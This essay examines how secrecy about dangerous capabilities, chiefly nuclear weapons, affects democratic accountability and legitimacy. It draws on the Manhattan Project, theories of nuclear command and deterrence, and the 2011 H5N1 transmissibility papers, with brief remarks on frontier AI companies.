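# Secrecy around dangerous capabilities and its effect on democratic legitimacy and accountability

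## What secrecy, legitimacy and accountability mean, and what to ask of a secret

Some governments and companies hold weapons or technologies that could cause mass harm, and they keep much of what they know about them secret. This is a problem in a democracy, because citizens and their representatives should be able to control those who hold power over them, and they cannot control what they know nothing about. Nuclear weapons have posed this problem since the 1940s. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now extends it to private companies.

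The clearest case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In his public statement of 6 August 1945, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, President Harry Truman put its cost at two billion dollars. *The Manhattan Project*, a later history, gives about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Construction employed 125,000 people at its peak, and Truman said few of the workers knew what they had been producing.

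Nor did most of the legislators who paid for it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, let each person know only what the job required, and according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, he applied this rule to members of Congress too. At first the army drew on money that Congress had already voted under general military headings. By early 1944 the sums had outgrown that method. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues therefore briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February and four senators in June, out of 531 members of Congress. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who reconstructed the episode, explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that $800 million then went through under the phrase "expediting production". She searched the floor debates of both chambers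 and found nobody asking about it. (Edmondson says that "seven or eight" legislators knew; the official history names seven.)

Truman had been vice-president for less than three months when Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Nobody had briefed him on the atomic bomb project, and according to the US Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, he did not know it existed. Vice-presidents were not always excluded, since his predecessor, Henry Wallace, had sat in the small group that set policy on uranium, according to the same department. Stimson raised the subject briefly after Truman took office, and on 24 April he asked for a proper talk on "a highly secret matter" (Stimson 1945, *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*). Truman received the full briefing the next day, less than fifteen weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

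### The terms

A dangerous capability is a state's, company's or AI model's ability to cause or enable harm on a mass scale, for example through nuclear, biological or cyber attack. Secrecy is the deliberate withholding of information. When a state imposes it by law, it is usually called classification, and someone who breaks it may go to prison. Confidentiality rests on contract or company policy, and an employee who breaks it more often faces dismissal or a lawsuit. Secrecy can also be voluntary. In June 1943 the US Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to keep quiet about atomic energy, and most of them did.

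Secrecy that began as a deliberate decision may continue through neglect. Alex Wellerstein, who wrote a history of American nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021) in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that many old documents remain closed only because no official has reviewed them. Somebody once decided to withhold those papers, but perhaps nobody could defend that decision today. Outsiders can't distinguish them from papers that officials still have a reason to withhold.

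### Accountability in three steps

Accountability is a relation between a power-holder and an overseer, meaning any body entitled to question the holder of a secret, such as a legislature, court, auditor, inspector or regulator. The power-holder must first tell the overseer what it is doing, then answer the overseer's questions, and then face consequences if the answers are bad, such as a loss of funds, a dismissal or an order to stop. Secrecy can defeat accountability at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which step fails.

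For most members of Congress in 1944, accountability failed at the first step. They had no information, so they had no questions to ask and no reason to vote against anything.

By early 1945 some members of Congress had begun asking questions. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Robert Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, described how he and a colleague asked a House subcommittee for more money in closed session. They told the subcommittee that the project was of the most secret character and that the government had spent $1.2 billion on it. They declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object. The overseers had some information, though very little given the sum spent, and accountability failed at the second step.

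Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was less obliging. He had heard rumours of waste and wanted to inspect the sites. At a meeting in February 1945, Patterson told him and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself, so the official answering to Congress could not have answered fully even if he had wanted to. Engel replied that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The threat had some effect, as Stimson and John Taber, a fellow Republican, talked Engel out of objecting on the House floor only by promising him a visit. In May he and four other members spent two days at the project's plant in Tennessee. An overseer who can impose consequences at the third step can sometimes use that power to get information at the first. The inspection was still modest, since Groves guided it himself and the army had by then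 spent most of the money.

In June 1943, two years before he became president, Truman was leading a Senate committee that investigated waste in war production. The committee began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium plant. Stimson asked Truman to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it. Stimson nominally accepted the consequences, but Truman gave up the inquiry and the answers it could have provided. An official's promise to take responsibility is of little use to an overseer who cannot find out what the official has done.

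Secrecy is only one cause of failed accountability, and blaming it for every failure leads to the wrong remedies. *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (Garamendi, 2026) argues that Congress has grown too deferential to the military on nuclear weapons. John Garamendi is a Democratic congressman and a long-standing advocate of arms control, so he is describing a dispute he is part of. But his leading example does not depend on classified facts. The Sentinel missile programme is publicly known to be badly late and over budget, and he complains that Congress has failed to hold hearings on it. Congress already has the information and has not used it, so more disclosure would not help much.

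### Deep and shallow secrets

How much an overseer can do also depends on whether it knows that a secret exists. A secret is deep if the people it is kept from do not know that anyone is withholding anything, and shallow if they know that something is being withheld but not what it is.

The atomic bomb was a deep secret to the ordinary member of Congress who voted for "expediting production" in 1944. It was a shallow secret to Engel in 1945, because he knew that the army was hiding something large in Tennessee. Engel could complain, bargain and threaten without knowing any physics. A member who had seen only a dull line in a spending bill could do none of this. A deep secret therefore damages accountability more than a shallow one of the same size. It is also much harder to defend, because outsiders cannot ask for a justification of something they don't know exists.

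A secret can be deep for one person and shallow for another, and its depth can change. For Truman, the Manhattan Project was a shallow secret by 1943. That July he wrote to the former senator Lewis Schwellenbach that the land near Pasco was for a plant connected with a secret weapon of great explosive force, but he was not briefed on the project until 1945. Large projects are also harder to keep deeply secret. Patterson noted that with 120,000 people employed at the various sites, members of Congress were hearing about the project from their constituents. Drawing on the army's declassified history, Steven Aftergood (2014) counts more than 1,500 leak investigations. By the last winter of the war, the secret was becoming shallow for Congress too. According to Aftergood, the project nevertheless became the template for the secret programmes of the Cold War, including budgets that conceal their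 purpose and minimal notice to Congress.

### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over people. Perceived legitimacy is those people's belief that the right exists. Polls can measure this belief, but deciding whether the right exists requires argument.

The distinction matters because writers on secrecy often claim that it harms "legitimacy" without saying which sense they mean. *Official Secrecy*, a study in democratic theory, argues that secrecy treats citizens as incompetent, reduces accountability and diminishes the state's legitimacy, even where it may be a necessary evil. Most of its argument concerns the state's right to rule. Democratic theory presumes that citizens can make competent political decisions. Such decisions need information, but the state withholds it on matters as grave as war and nuclear weapons. If a government's authority rests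 on its citizens' judgement, it weakens that authority by withholding what they need to judge. The study also warns that secrecy breeds paranoid thinking, which concerns people's belief in the state's right to rule.

A secret can damage a government's right to rule without changing the public's belief in that right. The 1944 appropriation for the atomic bomb may be an example. The public kept trusting the government because it knew of no reason not to, but whether the government's right to rule suffered is debatable. In the project's defence, an elected president had ordered it in wartime, the leaders of both parties in both chambers had agreed to fund it, and the government announced the weapon on the day it was first used. Against that, those leaders had also agreed to prevent discussion, so about 520 other members voted without knowing what they were funding, and no voter could hold any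 of them to account for the bomb before it was dropped. The second argument seems stronger for the decision to use the weapon, because wartime urgency explains hiding a factory better than it explains leaving the whole question of use to a handful of people.

A government can also lose some trust without losing any of its right to rule, as when an official with proper authority blacks out a minor technical detail for a sound reason and a reader suspects a crime. Wellerstein once obtained two copies of the same classification guide, censored differently by two officials, and could sometimes recover the full text by comparing them. Most of what the officials had removed was boring, such as the size of a nozzle. Yet he says that in the 1970s a significant number of Americans came to see corruption behind secrecy. He warns that secrecy can also earn undeserved trust, because people who see its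 rituals may assume that everything inside must be well run.

Evidence about public trust cannot settle whether a secret is compatible with democratic rule, because a deep secret, one whose existence the public doesn't suspect, cannot reduce that trust while it stays hidden.

### The basic conflict

Some information about a dangerous capability would help an attacker but may also be what citizens need to judge their government. For example, taxpayers who want to know whether a weapon works need to know its weaknesses, which an enemy could exploit. Most disputes about secrecy arise from this overlap, because a government cannot publish such information for its citizens without also giving it to attackers.

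The severity of the conflict depends first on how much the information alone would help someone acquire the capability. Wellerstein thinks nuclear secrets are probably much less valuable than the secrecy system implies. Written facts are rarely enough, because a would-be bomb maker also needs skilled people, fissile material and a huge industrial plant. By his account, even the documents that the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union mainly helped Soviet scientists check and coordinate work they were already doing. A computer virus is different because anyone who has its code has the finished weapon. A secrecy rule designed for one dangerous technology therefore can't be applied to another without asking again how much the information alone would help. Defenders of nuclear secrecy can still argue that withholding facts may at least slow a new nuclear state down and give diplomats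 time, which Wellerstein considers reasonable but hard to prove.

Secrecy's harm to citizens appears only as secrets accumulate. Releasing any single technical fact would do democracy almost no visible good, and someone can always imagine a terrorist or a hostile state for whom it is the missing piece. An official who weighs the facts one at a time will therefore keep nearly all of them secret, and each choice will be defensible. Wellerstein holds that the accumulated secrets have moved nuclear policy into a world of its own, where a very small number of people decide matters that affect hundreds of millions. They also discourage debate about things that are public. He says even scholars will decline to discuss the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons because they assume too much of it is secret, although a good deal of information is available.

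Another problem is that the holder of a secret often cannot justify it without revealing it. An official could perhaps persuade a sceptic by explaining exactly how a certain fact would help North Korean weapon designers, but the explanation would contain the fact. The official therefore cites only "national security", and the sceptic has to accept or reject that claim without hearing the explanation.

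The Manhattan Project shows how badly the trade can turn out for the overseers, because the secret was kept better from most of Congress than from the Soviet Union. Counterintelligence agents knew as early as February 1943 that Soviet agents were obtaining data from the project's laboratory at Berkeley, a year before Stimson briefed the Speaker of the House. When Truman told Joseph Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon, Stalin already knew from his spies. Groves's first concern, however, was Germany and Japan, and his agents found no evidence of Axis espionage against the project. That is consistent with secrecy having achieved its main purpose, but also with the Germans never having tried very hard to find out about it.

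### What to ask of a secret

Someone judging a particular secret can ask the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Does the capability itself require secrecy, and with it rule by a few? If it does, the real choice is whether a democracy should possess the thing at all.
2. Is the reason for the secret good, and does the secrecy stay within it? Groves could point to a war. The 1946 law that made nuclear information secret from the moment it exists came after the war had ended.
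3. Who authorised the secret, and is that enough? Roosevelt approved the briefings of 1944, but theories of justified secrecy disagree on whether the consent of elected leaders can stand in for that of citizens.
4. Can overseers see what they need to see, and can they do anything about it?
5. Does the secrecy bring coercion with it? The wartime army censored the mail at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and planted undercover agents among the project's own staff.
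6. Does it matter that the holder is a company? Voters cannot remove its directors. It may put an AI model to work inside the firm without ever releasing it (internal deployment), or give the model's most dangerous functions only to selected users (restricted release), and no legislature need vote on either.
7. What does the secrecy do to public trust, and would disclosure do better?
8. What could make the secret checkable by people who may not see all of it? Taber and another congressman, Wigglesworth, hit on a small answer in February 1945. They urged Patterson to show Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, roads, housing and factories, and Patterson recommended it to Stimson. Such a paper would let a congressman look for waste and tell him nothing about how to build a bomb.

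## Whether weapons of mass harm force secrecy and rule by a few

Some political theorists hold that nuclear weapons can exist only if a few people control them and keep much of what they know secret. If that is true, better oversight cannot make control of the weapons democratic. Otherwise, secrecy and concentrated command are policy choices, and citizens can ask for the reasons behind them.

Few people dispute who decides on nuclear use, but there is disagreement about whether a democracy with nuclear weapons could arrange it differently. Sterre van Buuren reports in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) that the executive decides in every nuclear-armed state on which researchers have information. Usually a president or prime minister decides alone, and at most a handful of officials, mainly military, check the order. In France two officers verify it. This concentration of authority in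 one leader is known as nuclear monarchy. In 1974, while facing impeachment, Richard Nixon told reporters that he could pick up the telephone in his office and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later.

### A rigid chain of command

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argues that some technologies are political by nature, and the atomic bomb is his most obvious example. He reasons that the bomb is so lethal that nobody can tolerate unpredictable behaviour around it, and that only a centralised, strictly hierarchical chain of command, closed to outside influence, can keep that behaviour predictable. He concludes that "the internal social system of the bomb must be authoritarian", whatever kind of government owns it.

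Winner distinguishes technologies that require a political arrangement from those that merely suit one. Advocates of solar power say it suits a democracy because small communities can run it themselves, but a dictatorship could use it too. Winner thinks the bomb requires hierarchy within the system that controls it, though not in the society around it. He says democracies must try to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading to the rest of politics, and he evidently thinks they have some chance of succeeding.

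Even if both premises are true, they don't show that one person must rule. A missile crew could obey a committee of legislators as strictly as it obeys a president. Nor do they show that much secrecy is necessary, since the public can know what a rigid chain of command costs, how many weapons it controls and who may give the order. Winner himself gives a reason to be wary of stretching the argument. He observes that people in societies that depend on large technical systems tend to dismiss any appeal to liberty or equality as impractical.

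### Experts as guardians

Winner's argument leaves open who should stand at the top of the chain. One old answer is the people who know most. In a 1953 essay excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), Robert Dahl, a Yale political scientist and theorist of democracy, stated as fact that democratic politics did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) considered whether such policy should therefore belong to "guardians", rulers of the kind Plato imagined, who owe their position to superior knowledge and virtue.

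The case for guardians is that nuclear policy is extraordinarily complex and could harm more people than any other policy. Good decisions about it take moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which Dahl means the ability and will to pursue the public good. On this view, a small, well-trained group should decide because it can have more of all three than ordinary citizens.

Dahl grants that the subject is hard and requires all three qualities, but he denies that any identifiable group has them. The hardest questions in nuclear policy are moral, such as whether a country may risk a nuclear war in order to prevent one, which targets it may aim at, and whether it should fire back after its own cities are destroyed. Strategists' training doesn't help them answer these questions better, and Dahl suspects that it may even dull their moral sense.

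Dahl is also unimpressed by the experts' technical record. American planners decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.

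Expertise also cannot settle some choices. Dahl imagines two strategies. One offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if it fails, virtually every American dies. The other offers a much lower chance of avoiding war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. An expert might be able to estimate the probabilities, although Dahl doubts even that. But any citizen is as entitled as an expert to judge how much risk to accept for which benefit.

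Dahl's last objection is that guardians would hold power permanently, leaving the people no remedy but revolution. An American president is not a true guardian, because voters can take back the authority they delegate. The president may still depend on specialists more than the formal chain of command suggests. Dahl quotes the official who looked after the "Football", the case with the president's launch messages, from the Johnson through the Carter administrations. The official said that no new president received more than a single memorandum on its contents, and that none could open it himself.

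These objections seem enough to refute the claim that experts deserve to make nuclear policy. They do not weaken the claim that somebody has to decide within minutes, because a wiser public would not decide any faster.

### Minutes to decide

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues from speed. His term for the result is "nuclear despotism", and van Buuren sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

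1. No state can reliably stop ballistic missiles in flight, so a state that wants protection relies on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to strike back.
2. An enemy's missiles could land within minutes of detection and destroy the weapons, or the people with authority to order their use.
3. The order to strike back must therefore come within those minutes.
4. A legislature or any other large body cannot deliberate that fast.
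5. One person must therefore hold the authority, and must hold it permanently, because an attack could come at any time.

Many states give their leaders emergency powers during a crisis and take them back when it ends, but by this argument the nuclear emergency never ends. Deudney also argues more broadly that states give up more democratic procedure as the outside threat grows. Whether they also become more coercive at home is a separate debate, about "garrison states".

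The argument from speed comes closer than Winner's to showing that one person must decide. But it applies only to responding to an attack that has already begun, and it doesn't justify secrecy, since a single leader could hold launch authority under public rules.

### Weapons that need no army

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, explains the argument of her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*. She argues that a country may rightly go to war only if its people consent, and that the American constitution puts two checks on war to make sure they do. Congress must declare it, and the population must be willing to fight it. She insists that the second check is real, citing the roughly 250,000 Confederate soldiers who deserted during the Civil War and Winston Churchill's complaint after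 the First World War that his soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia.

Scarry calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" weapons because a very small number of people can use them to kill a very large number. A nuclear attack does not require a mass of soldiers, who could stop it by refusing to fight, and an incoming attack leaves no time for Congress to act. Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons and the social contract are incompatible, and that the country has to give up one of them.

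Reviewers have mostly attacked the constitutional part of Scarry's argument. Scarry reads the Second Amendment's right to bear arms as giving all citizens a share in the use of the nation's force. *Bomb Control*, a 2015 review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds this unconvincing because the arms the amendment's drafters knew were rifles and cannon that individuals could handle. The reviewer adds that Congress has delegated authority to the president to respond quickly in an emergency. An older precedent is the Roman Republic, whose constitution allowed for a temporary dictator. A New York Times review, republished in India by Business Standard as *Absolute power*, calls the argument "highly abstract". It points out that Congress gave up most of its war-making power long ago and that the United States ended conscription after Vietnam, so the checks Scarry wants to restore had already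 stopped working.

The last objection weakens Scarry's history in particular. She dates the decline of Congress to the invention of the bomb, but Congress never declared war in Vietnam, and the speed of missiles cannot explain that because the war was conventional. The Roman precedent is less damaging than it looks, because a Roman dictator's powers were meant to be temporary, whereas the president's nuclear authority is permanent. Whatever the Second Amendment means, a government needs the cooperation of many thousands of people to fight a conventional war but not to fire nuclear missiles.

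### When one decider is necessary

Van Buuren's article is the most useful of these works for judging an actual arrangement, because she asks whether each limit on democracy comes from the weapon or from a strategy for using it. She defines democracy by its procedures, which must let citizens control decisions in at least one of three ways, by electing and removing representatives, by pressing the government through parties, unions and other organisations, or by taking part directly, as in a referendum. Under a single launch authority, citizens can control the decision only through elections. She assumes for the sake of argument that deterrence works and is worth its risks; a democracy that thought otherwise would do better to disarm.

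She first argues that Deudney's argument does not apply to the first use of nuclear weapons, because a government considering it has no enemy missile in the air and no deadline of minutes. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a nuclear first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Open debate might provoke the enemy into striking, but a small group of discreet legislators or judges could take part. A government facing imminent defeat, or considering a pre-emptive strike, would have less time, but still far more than a few minutes. George Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, a short notice on the history *Bomb Power*, also thought that the end of the Cold War should allow more deliberative decisions alongside deterrence. Speed therefore cannot justify letting one person decide on first use, which turns a conventional war into a nuclear one.

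For retaliation, the case for a single decider depends on a chain of conditions, and it fails if any one of them fails.

The first condition is that the state needs to retaliate. Retaliation does not stop missiles already on their way. At best it destroys weapons the enemy has not yet fired, which might save some people in a large country with a dispersed population. It would protect nobody in a country that the first missiles had already destroyed. A 1954 estimate held that ten 10-megaton thermonuclear warheads would effectively destroy the United Kingdom, and about fifteen would destroy France.

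Deterrence still gives smaller states a reason to prepare to retaliate. An enemy may hold back because it fears revenge, even if that revenge would be pointless and is not certain to come. Van Buuren cites Thomas Schelling, who argued that uncertain threats can deter, and Kenneth Waltz, who argued that the prospect of nuclear devastation makes leaders extremely cautious.

Nuclear weapons force rule by a few only if the state also needs to retaliate quickly. Submarines and mobile launchers should survive a first strike, and they could fire days, weeks or even months later. The *Bomb Control* reviewer therefore proposes taking the vulnerable land-based missiles off high alert, which would give the president hours or days to consult. Van Buuren sees a weakness in relying on surviving weapons, because the people with authority to fire them may be dead. Politicians gather in capitals, and one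 strike could kill the leader and most of the designated successors. India plans for delayed retaliation, which would leave time to form a new government first, but a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack might be invaded before it managed to do so. Taking missiles off alert therefore allows for consultation only if enough of the officials who would take part survive.

Finally, the argument holds only if a quick decision requires a single leader, but a government could give others the authority in advance. British missile submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, to be opened after a nuclear attack. France appears to have provisions for passing the decision to an unelected *inconnu de province*, an anonymous person outside Paris. Voters cannot hold either arrangement to account, because the British orders and the French person's identity are secret. Van Buuren calls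 the result a paradox because supporters of democracy want an elected leader to decide, but that leader must do so before the missiles land, which leaves no time for anyone else to take part.

French writers on deterrence offer another reason for a single decider. De Cordoue (2026), in *Les paramètres industriels d’une dissuasion nucléaire élargie*, lists the weapons, a doctrine and one person's power to decide as the three elements that make deterrence credible. An adversary might well expect a committee to hesitate or split. This argument does not depend on having only minutes to decide, so it would also cover first use. But it depends on what foreign leaders believe, which is very hard to test because no attack happens when deterrence succeeds. Van Buuren, in a shorter essay, *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, thinks that concentrating power makes a threat only marginally more believable.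 She explains that governments do it anyway because officials have a strong incentive to assume the worst when the stakes are this high and nobody knows how much is enough to deter an attack.

Defenders can reply that the nuclear monarch is elected and that parliaments fund the arsenal. This reply has some merit. American presidents were limited to the weapons that Congress was willing to fund. In France, Kempf (2018) found solid public support for the bomb and agreement on deterrence across much of the political spectrum, though he also found the debate tightly controlled. But van Buuren rightly objects that approving an arsenal is not consenting to any particular use of it. Approval also means less when it is badly informed. According to Harvard Magazine, most Americans in a 2004 poll thought that their country had about 200 nuclear weapons, when it had thousands. And the 1944 congressional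 vote on "expediting production" shows that a legislature can fund a weapon without knowing that it exists.

### Voters who want the threat but not the use

Elections would give citizens more control if candidates said when they would use nuclear weapons. Van Buuren argues that candidates who believe in deterrence cannot honestly do so. Firing at a nuclear-armed enemy would probably lead to the destruction of one's own country, so the enemy has good reason to doubt a threat to fire. To make the threat believable, leaders say they are willing to fire, whatever they privately intend.

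Suppose most voters want nuclear weapons as a threat but never want anyone to fire them. If they say so in a referendum, or elect a candidate who promises never to fire the weapons, the enemy learns that the threat is empty. The credibility paradox is that these voters can get the policy they want only by not openly asking for it. A public that is willing to fight a nuclear war, or one that wants to give up the weapons, does not face this paradox because it can state its wishes openly and have them carried out.

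The paradox also makes it hard for voters to choose between candidates, because one who would never fire has to sound exactly like one who would. If voters assume that both are bluffing, they may elect somebody who means it without having consented to nuclear war. If they take both at their word, those who want the threat made but never carried out have nobody to vote for. Even after leaving office, leaders who admit that they might not have fired often face criticism.

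*Débat démocratique sur l'arme nucléaire*, by the Belgian defence analysts De Neve and Dumoulin, responds to a French op-ed that called for a public debate on nuclear weapons. They conclude that the subject is ill suited to one. They accept that the wish for transparency may be legitimate, but argue that deterrence requires secrecy, speed and centralised decisions, and that a badly framed debate could make deterrence less credible at a dangerous time. They would prefer an informed reflection on the legitimacy and limits of deterrence to an attempt to "democratise" it.

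The credibility paradox supports this position, but only on the question of willingness to fire. Van Buuren warns that the same reasoning, taken further, would justify suppressing dissent, since any sign of public doubt might encourage an enemy. Nuclear-armed democracies have shielded the decision from public opinion rather than formally restricting speech for this purpose. Some French legislators believe that debate strengthens deterrence. When the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, held hearings on the subject, the speaker who introduced them said that deterrence in a democracy is credible if the whole nation understands and supports it. The speaker added that taxpayers were providing 37 billion euros for it under the military spending plan of the time. Bouveret and Collin (2026), in *Le tabou nucléaire s’érode, et la France porte une part de responsabilité*,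 later called for a wider debate as politicians began to promote French weapons as a guarantee of Europe's security.

Van Buuren thinks that secrets about credibility escape democratic control, because a leader who admits to concealing a bluff has given the bluff away. This is true of a leader's private intentions, but a government can still admit that it is withholding something. France openly declines to define the "vital interests" that it would defend with nuclear weapons, and a 2026 record of the Assemblée nationale describes the ambiguity as deliberate. Because citizens know that this shallow secret exists, they can at least argue about whether they want it.

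The paradox is no reason to hide what the weapons cost, how many accidents they have caused or who may order their use. It also doesn't obviously justify hiding how often leaders have come close to using them. Scarry lists nine occasions when presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using them, and says the public knew of only one at the time. The rest took 30 or 40 years to come out. She suggests that the president report the number of such occasions to Congress each year. The number alone would show an enemy that the option is serious, so it might even strengthen the threat, although disclosing the reasons for holding back could weaken it.

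A government could escape most of the paradox by relying on existential deterrence, the idea that nuclear weapons deter simply by existing. An enemy can never be sure that an arsenal will go unused, and that doubt may be enough to deter an attack. Leaders would then not need to proclaim their willingness to fire, and voters could openly tell them not to. The state also would not have to guarantee a rapid second strike, which is the main reason for letting one person decide. It could publish its costs, risks and nuclear history, and keep secret only the technical details that would help somebody build a bomb.

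Van Buuren acknowledges that existential deterrence is hard to adopt. Citizens would have to believe that the weapons will never be fired, while knowing that they deter only because they might be. She compares this to Orwell's "doublethink", though it is logically possible, since a person can think that an enemy will fear even an unlikely event. But the open debate that existential deterrence permits would also give a platform to people who want a firmer threat, and frightened voters might well side with them. A government's preference for a stronger posture is understandable, since it might not survive to correct a misjudgment of its enemy. But the posture is still a choice made under uncertainty, and officials who defend it should be able to say which threat it is meant to counter.

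A state could make its nuclear policy somewhat more democratic by giving up either rapid retaliation or ambiguity about its intentions. If it accepted delayed retaliation but stayed ambiguous, more people could share in the decision, though none would have a clear mandate from voters. If it dropped the ambiguity but still insisted on a rapid response, it could openly delegate the decision to officials under published rules. If it gave up both, it could settle nuclear policy democratically in advance.

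### The limits that no strategy removes

Some limits would remain even then, and van Buuren concludes from them that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy.

One pressure toward rule by a few is that nuclear weapons act quickly and take few people to use. Citizens can resist a conventional war after it starts by dodging the draft, refusing to work in arms factories or deserting. A nuclear exchange does not need their help and may be over before most of them know about it. This part of Scarry's argument does not depend on her constitutional history.

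Another limit on accountability comes from the destructiveness of these weapons. Voters can normally punish a government for a disastrous war, but a nuclear war may leave no voters, courts or parliament to do so. Democracies have recovered from conquest and occupation, but in those cases most of the population survived. Survivors of a nuclear war might not even be able to establish who fired first, or whether the attack was a response to a false alarm. This limit is strongest when the enemy can strike back. Japan could not retaliate in kind after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the American state remained intact and Truman faced the voters in 1948.

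The last is the exclusion of most of the people affected. Van Buuren relies on two principles from democratic theory. One gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and the other to everyone it coerces. A nuclear war could disrupt the climate and cause famine worldwide, and a nuclear threat coerces the population it is aimed at, so under either principle nearly all of humanity should have a vote. Even if every American and Russian could vote on a nuclear war between their countries, only about 6 per cent of humanity would take part. Close allies have no vote either. Fayet (2026) notes that when President Emmanuel Macron offered European partners a closer link to French deterrence in March 2026, he ruled out sharing the ultimate decision, its planning or its execution.

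This exclusion is the weakest ground for singling out nuclear weapons. Large countries' decisions about carbon emissions also affect people who have no vote in them, and van Buuren accepts that the limits she describes are not all unique to the bomb. The exclusion also has little to do with secrecy, since a referendum of fully informed Americans would exclude Indonesians as completely as a decision by the president alone. Speed and destructiveness do bear on secrecy, but they are reasons for less of it, not more, as officials usually suggest. If voters cannot stop a nuclear war or punish anyone after it, they can exercise control only beforehand, and they need information in peacetime to do so.

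### Features to compare

Four features of nuclear weapons do most of the work in these arguments. They need not occur together. An engineered virus might need few hands and kill on a vast scale, but an outbreak takes days or weeks to spread, so it gives no reason to leave decisions to one person. Anyone who claims that another dangerous capability, including a frontier AI model, is incompatible with open government can check it for each of them:

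- **Speed.** How long is there between a warning and the harm? Minutes exclude almost everyone from the decision, while two or three days would leave room for a group of legislators.
- **Few hands.** How many people must cooperate before anyone can use the capability? The more it takes, the more of them can refuse, or tell an overseer.
- **Scale.** Would the institutions that could punish a bad decision survive it? If not, all control has to come beforehand.
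- **No defence.** Can the target stop the attack or limit the damage? If it cannot, it has to rely on threats, and with them come the pressures towards bluffing and a single decider. The answer may depend on the opponent. According to *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, American missile defences might limit the damage from North Korea's small arsenal, but a Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm them.

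## Whether the reason for a secret is good, and whether secrecy has spread beyond it

The need for speed may explain why one person gives the order to retaliate, but not why a government hides what its weapons cost or how many accidents they have had. Van Buuren lists three other reasons officials give for nuclear secrecy: to stop other countries from building the bomb, to keep the arsenal safe from a surprise attack, and to keep the threat to use it believable. She accepts all three as important goals and sees a strong case for some nuclear secrecy. Biologists have had to consider a fourth reason, to withhold a recipe that a small group could follow.

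### What secrecy can protect

Even critics of nuclear secrecy usually accept that weapon designs should stay secret. In *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda*, Korda argues for much more openness but would keep details of how to build or get hold of a weapon classified. The best argument for this is that a government can later publish what it should not have withheld, but nobody can recall a published design, so an official who is unsure has a reason to wait. Judging each fact by itself is also risky, because a foreign laboratory may be able to combine several that look harmless.

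How long secrecy delays others is uncertain. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, gives an example from the historian Michael Gordin. Soviet epoxies, washers and solder differed from American ones, so Soviet engineers had to work out the properties of their own materials even in the few cases where spies had supplied full American details. This supports Wellerstein's doubts about the value of written secrets.

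The case for secrecy to protect the arsenal is easier to assess. A missile submarine survives a first strike only if the enemy can't find it, so its position has to be secret. By protecting the submarine, this secrecy also reduces the pressure to leave the launch decision to one person. The need to keep a position secret fades once the submarine has moved, although a long record of patrols might reveal habits.

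Secrecy to keep a threat believable reaches much further. It covers the bluffing that the credibility paradox encourages, and van Buuren notes that it may also cover past deployments, the reasons for decisions, estimates of acceptable losses and disagreements among officials. An enemy that knew half the cabinet opposed firing back might take a risk it would otherwise avoid, but voters would also want to know about that opposition.

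### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

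That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had a better argument for secrecy than most people who keep nuclear secrets. A bomb maker needs far more than written information, but a trained virologist who knew the mutations might need only a well-equipped laboratory, and the virus could then spread by itself.

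Supporters of publication replied that the details were also useful for defence. Health officials wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and other scientists needed the methods to check the work and prepare vaccines. The board had hoped to satisfy them by giving the full papers only to people with a legitimate need, but nobody found a workable way to do that in time. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

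The board reconsidered in March, with revised manuscripts and new information, including the authors' clarification that Fouchier's virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

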